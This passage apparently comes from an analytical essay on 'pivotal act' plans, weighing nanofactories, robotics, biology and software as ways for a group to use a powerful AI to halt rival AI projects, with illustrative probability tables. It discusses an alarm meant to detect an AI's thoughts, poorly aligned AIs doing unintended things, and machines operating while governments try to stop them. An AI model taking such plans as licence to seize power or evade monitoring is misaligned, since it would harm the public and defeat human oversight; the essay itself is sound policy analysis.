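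His version has two weaknesses. The alarm has to detect what the AI is thinking about, and his 2022 essay says nobody knows what goes on inside large neural networks. One commenter asked how he could know that anyone can design the technology for a pivotal act without thinking about people. Designing without thinking about people seems possible for a factory that makes simple products, but is much less likely for machines that have to keep working while governments try to stop them.

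Drexler also suggests a different use, in which AI systems would help people build strong physical defences before hostile systems appeared, so that whatever later AIs planned would have limited effect. The factories could stay sealed, because people would put the products to use. But a worldwide defence would need a great deal of equipment and the cooperation of many governments.

### How the conditions combine

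Suppose each of the four conditions has a 50% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

or about 6%. The 50% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these chances.

The conditions aren't independent, because the AI's ability affects all of them. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be extraordinary, which gives each condition an 80% chance, or merely good, which gives each a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now

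0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. Somebody who takes an extraordinary AI for granted would calculate 0.8⁴, or 41%. This may be one reason why some people find the plan natural and others find it absurd.

Greater ability doesn't help with everything, though. A more capable AI needs fewer experiments and can make better use of ordinary laboratories, but people find it harder to check. These invented figures show how much this matters:

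| Assumption | In time | Works on first large use | Does only what was intended | Available means are enough | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Very capable AI, reliably aligned | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Very capable AI, poorly aligned | 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| Weaker AI that people can check | 20% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 2% |

A very capable AI that people can't align leaves the group about where it started. Faster progress may also help the group's rivals, which would bring the deadline closer.

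An AI could not build a nanofactory if nanofactories are impossible, however intelligent it was. The table assumes they are feasible, but Snodin gave his less demanding version of the technology only a 20–70% chance of being feasible. Multiplying by that range lowers the table's best case from 66% to 13–46%.

Whether such odds are acceptable depends on the alternatives. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects the current course to kill everyone. Someone who thinks governments could agree to stop AI development, or that ordinary safety research will probably succeed, has much more to lose. The attempt is also dangerous, since the group has to run an AI that can build nanotechnology.

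### Substitutes that need no assembler

Some of the things people want from assemblers might come from technology that already works.

| Substitute | What it could offer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered biology | Self-copying and cheap production of complex molecules | Works only with soft materials, and organisms mutate and spread |
| Ordinary robotics | Large-scale production with known materials | Needs mines, power and land, and everybody can see it |
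| Better software | Action within hours, with no factory | Can't easily reach equipment that is offline |

Living things already copy themselves quickly, and Epoch AI notes that even fruit fly populations can double in days. An AI could use engineered cells to make medicines and materials in bulk, but not the stiff, dry machinery that Drexler wants.

Robots would probably copy themselves more slowly than nanofactories, but they could start from existing industry. According to Epoch AI, Damon Binder's study found that robot-built solar power could double in a matter of weeks. If robots and their equipment doubled every four weeks, 1,000 tonnes would become a million tonnes in 40 weeks. A nanofactory starting at the mass of a bacterium and doubling daily would reach a million tonnes in 80 days. The robots would reach a million tonnes first if the first assembler took over 200 days longer to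 develop than they did.

Software could act fastest, but a pivotal act has to stop nearly every rival. The Stuxnet program is thought to have destroyed only about a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Rivals could keep their most important work offline and restore the rest from backups. Software might do more good by fixing security flaws or helping governments check that other countries are keeping an agreement.

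MIRI's essay argues that weak substitutes can't work, because if a safe, weak AI were enough to stop every other project, people could probably already stop them without it. The argument is about how much power the act needs, and it doesn't show that the power has to come from assemblers. A million tonnes of robots would be powerful too, though people would still have to trust the AI that ran them. A plan that used robots wouldn't depend on whether nanofactories are possible, and engineers already know a good deal about how robots fail.

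An AI able to build assemblers within months would probably also be excellent at biology, robotics and software. It would have other options before its first assembler was running, and a group with government support might never need the assembler. Nanotechnology would matter more to a small group without industrial backing. It would also matter if the AI were good at designing molecules and little else, as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology-only AI is supposed to be. He wants an AI that never thinks about people, which would rule out many of the alternatives, because running a robot industry or persuading governments means constantly dealing with people.
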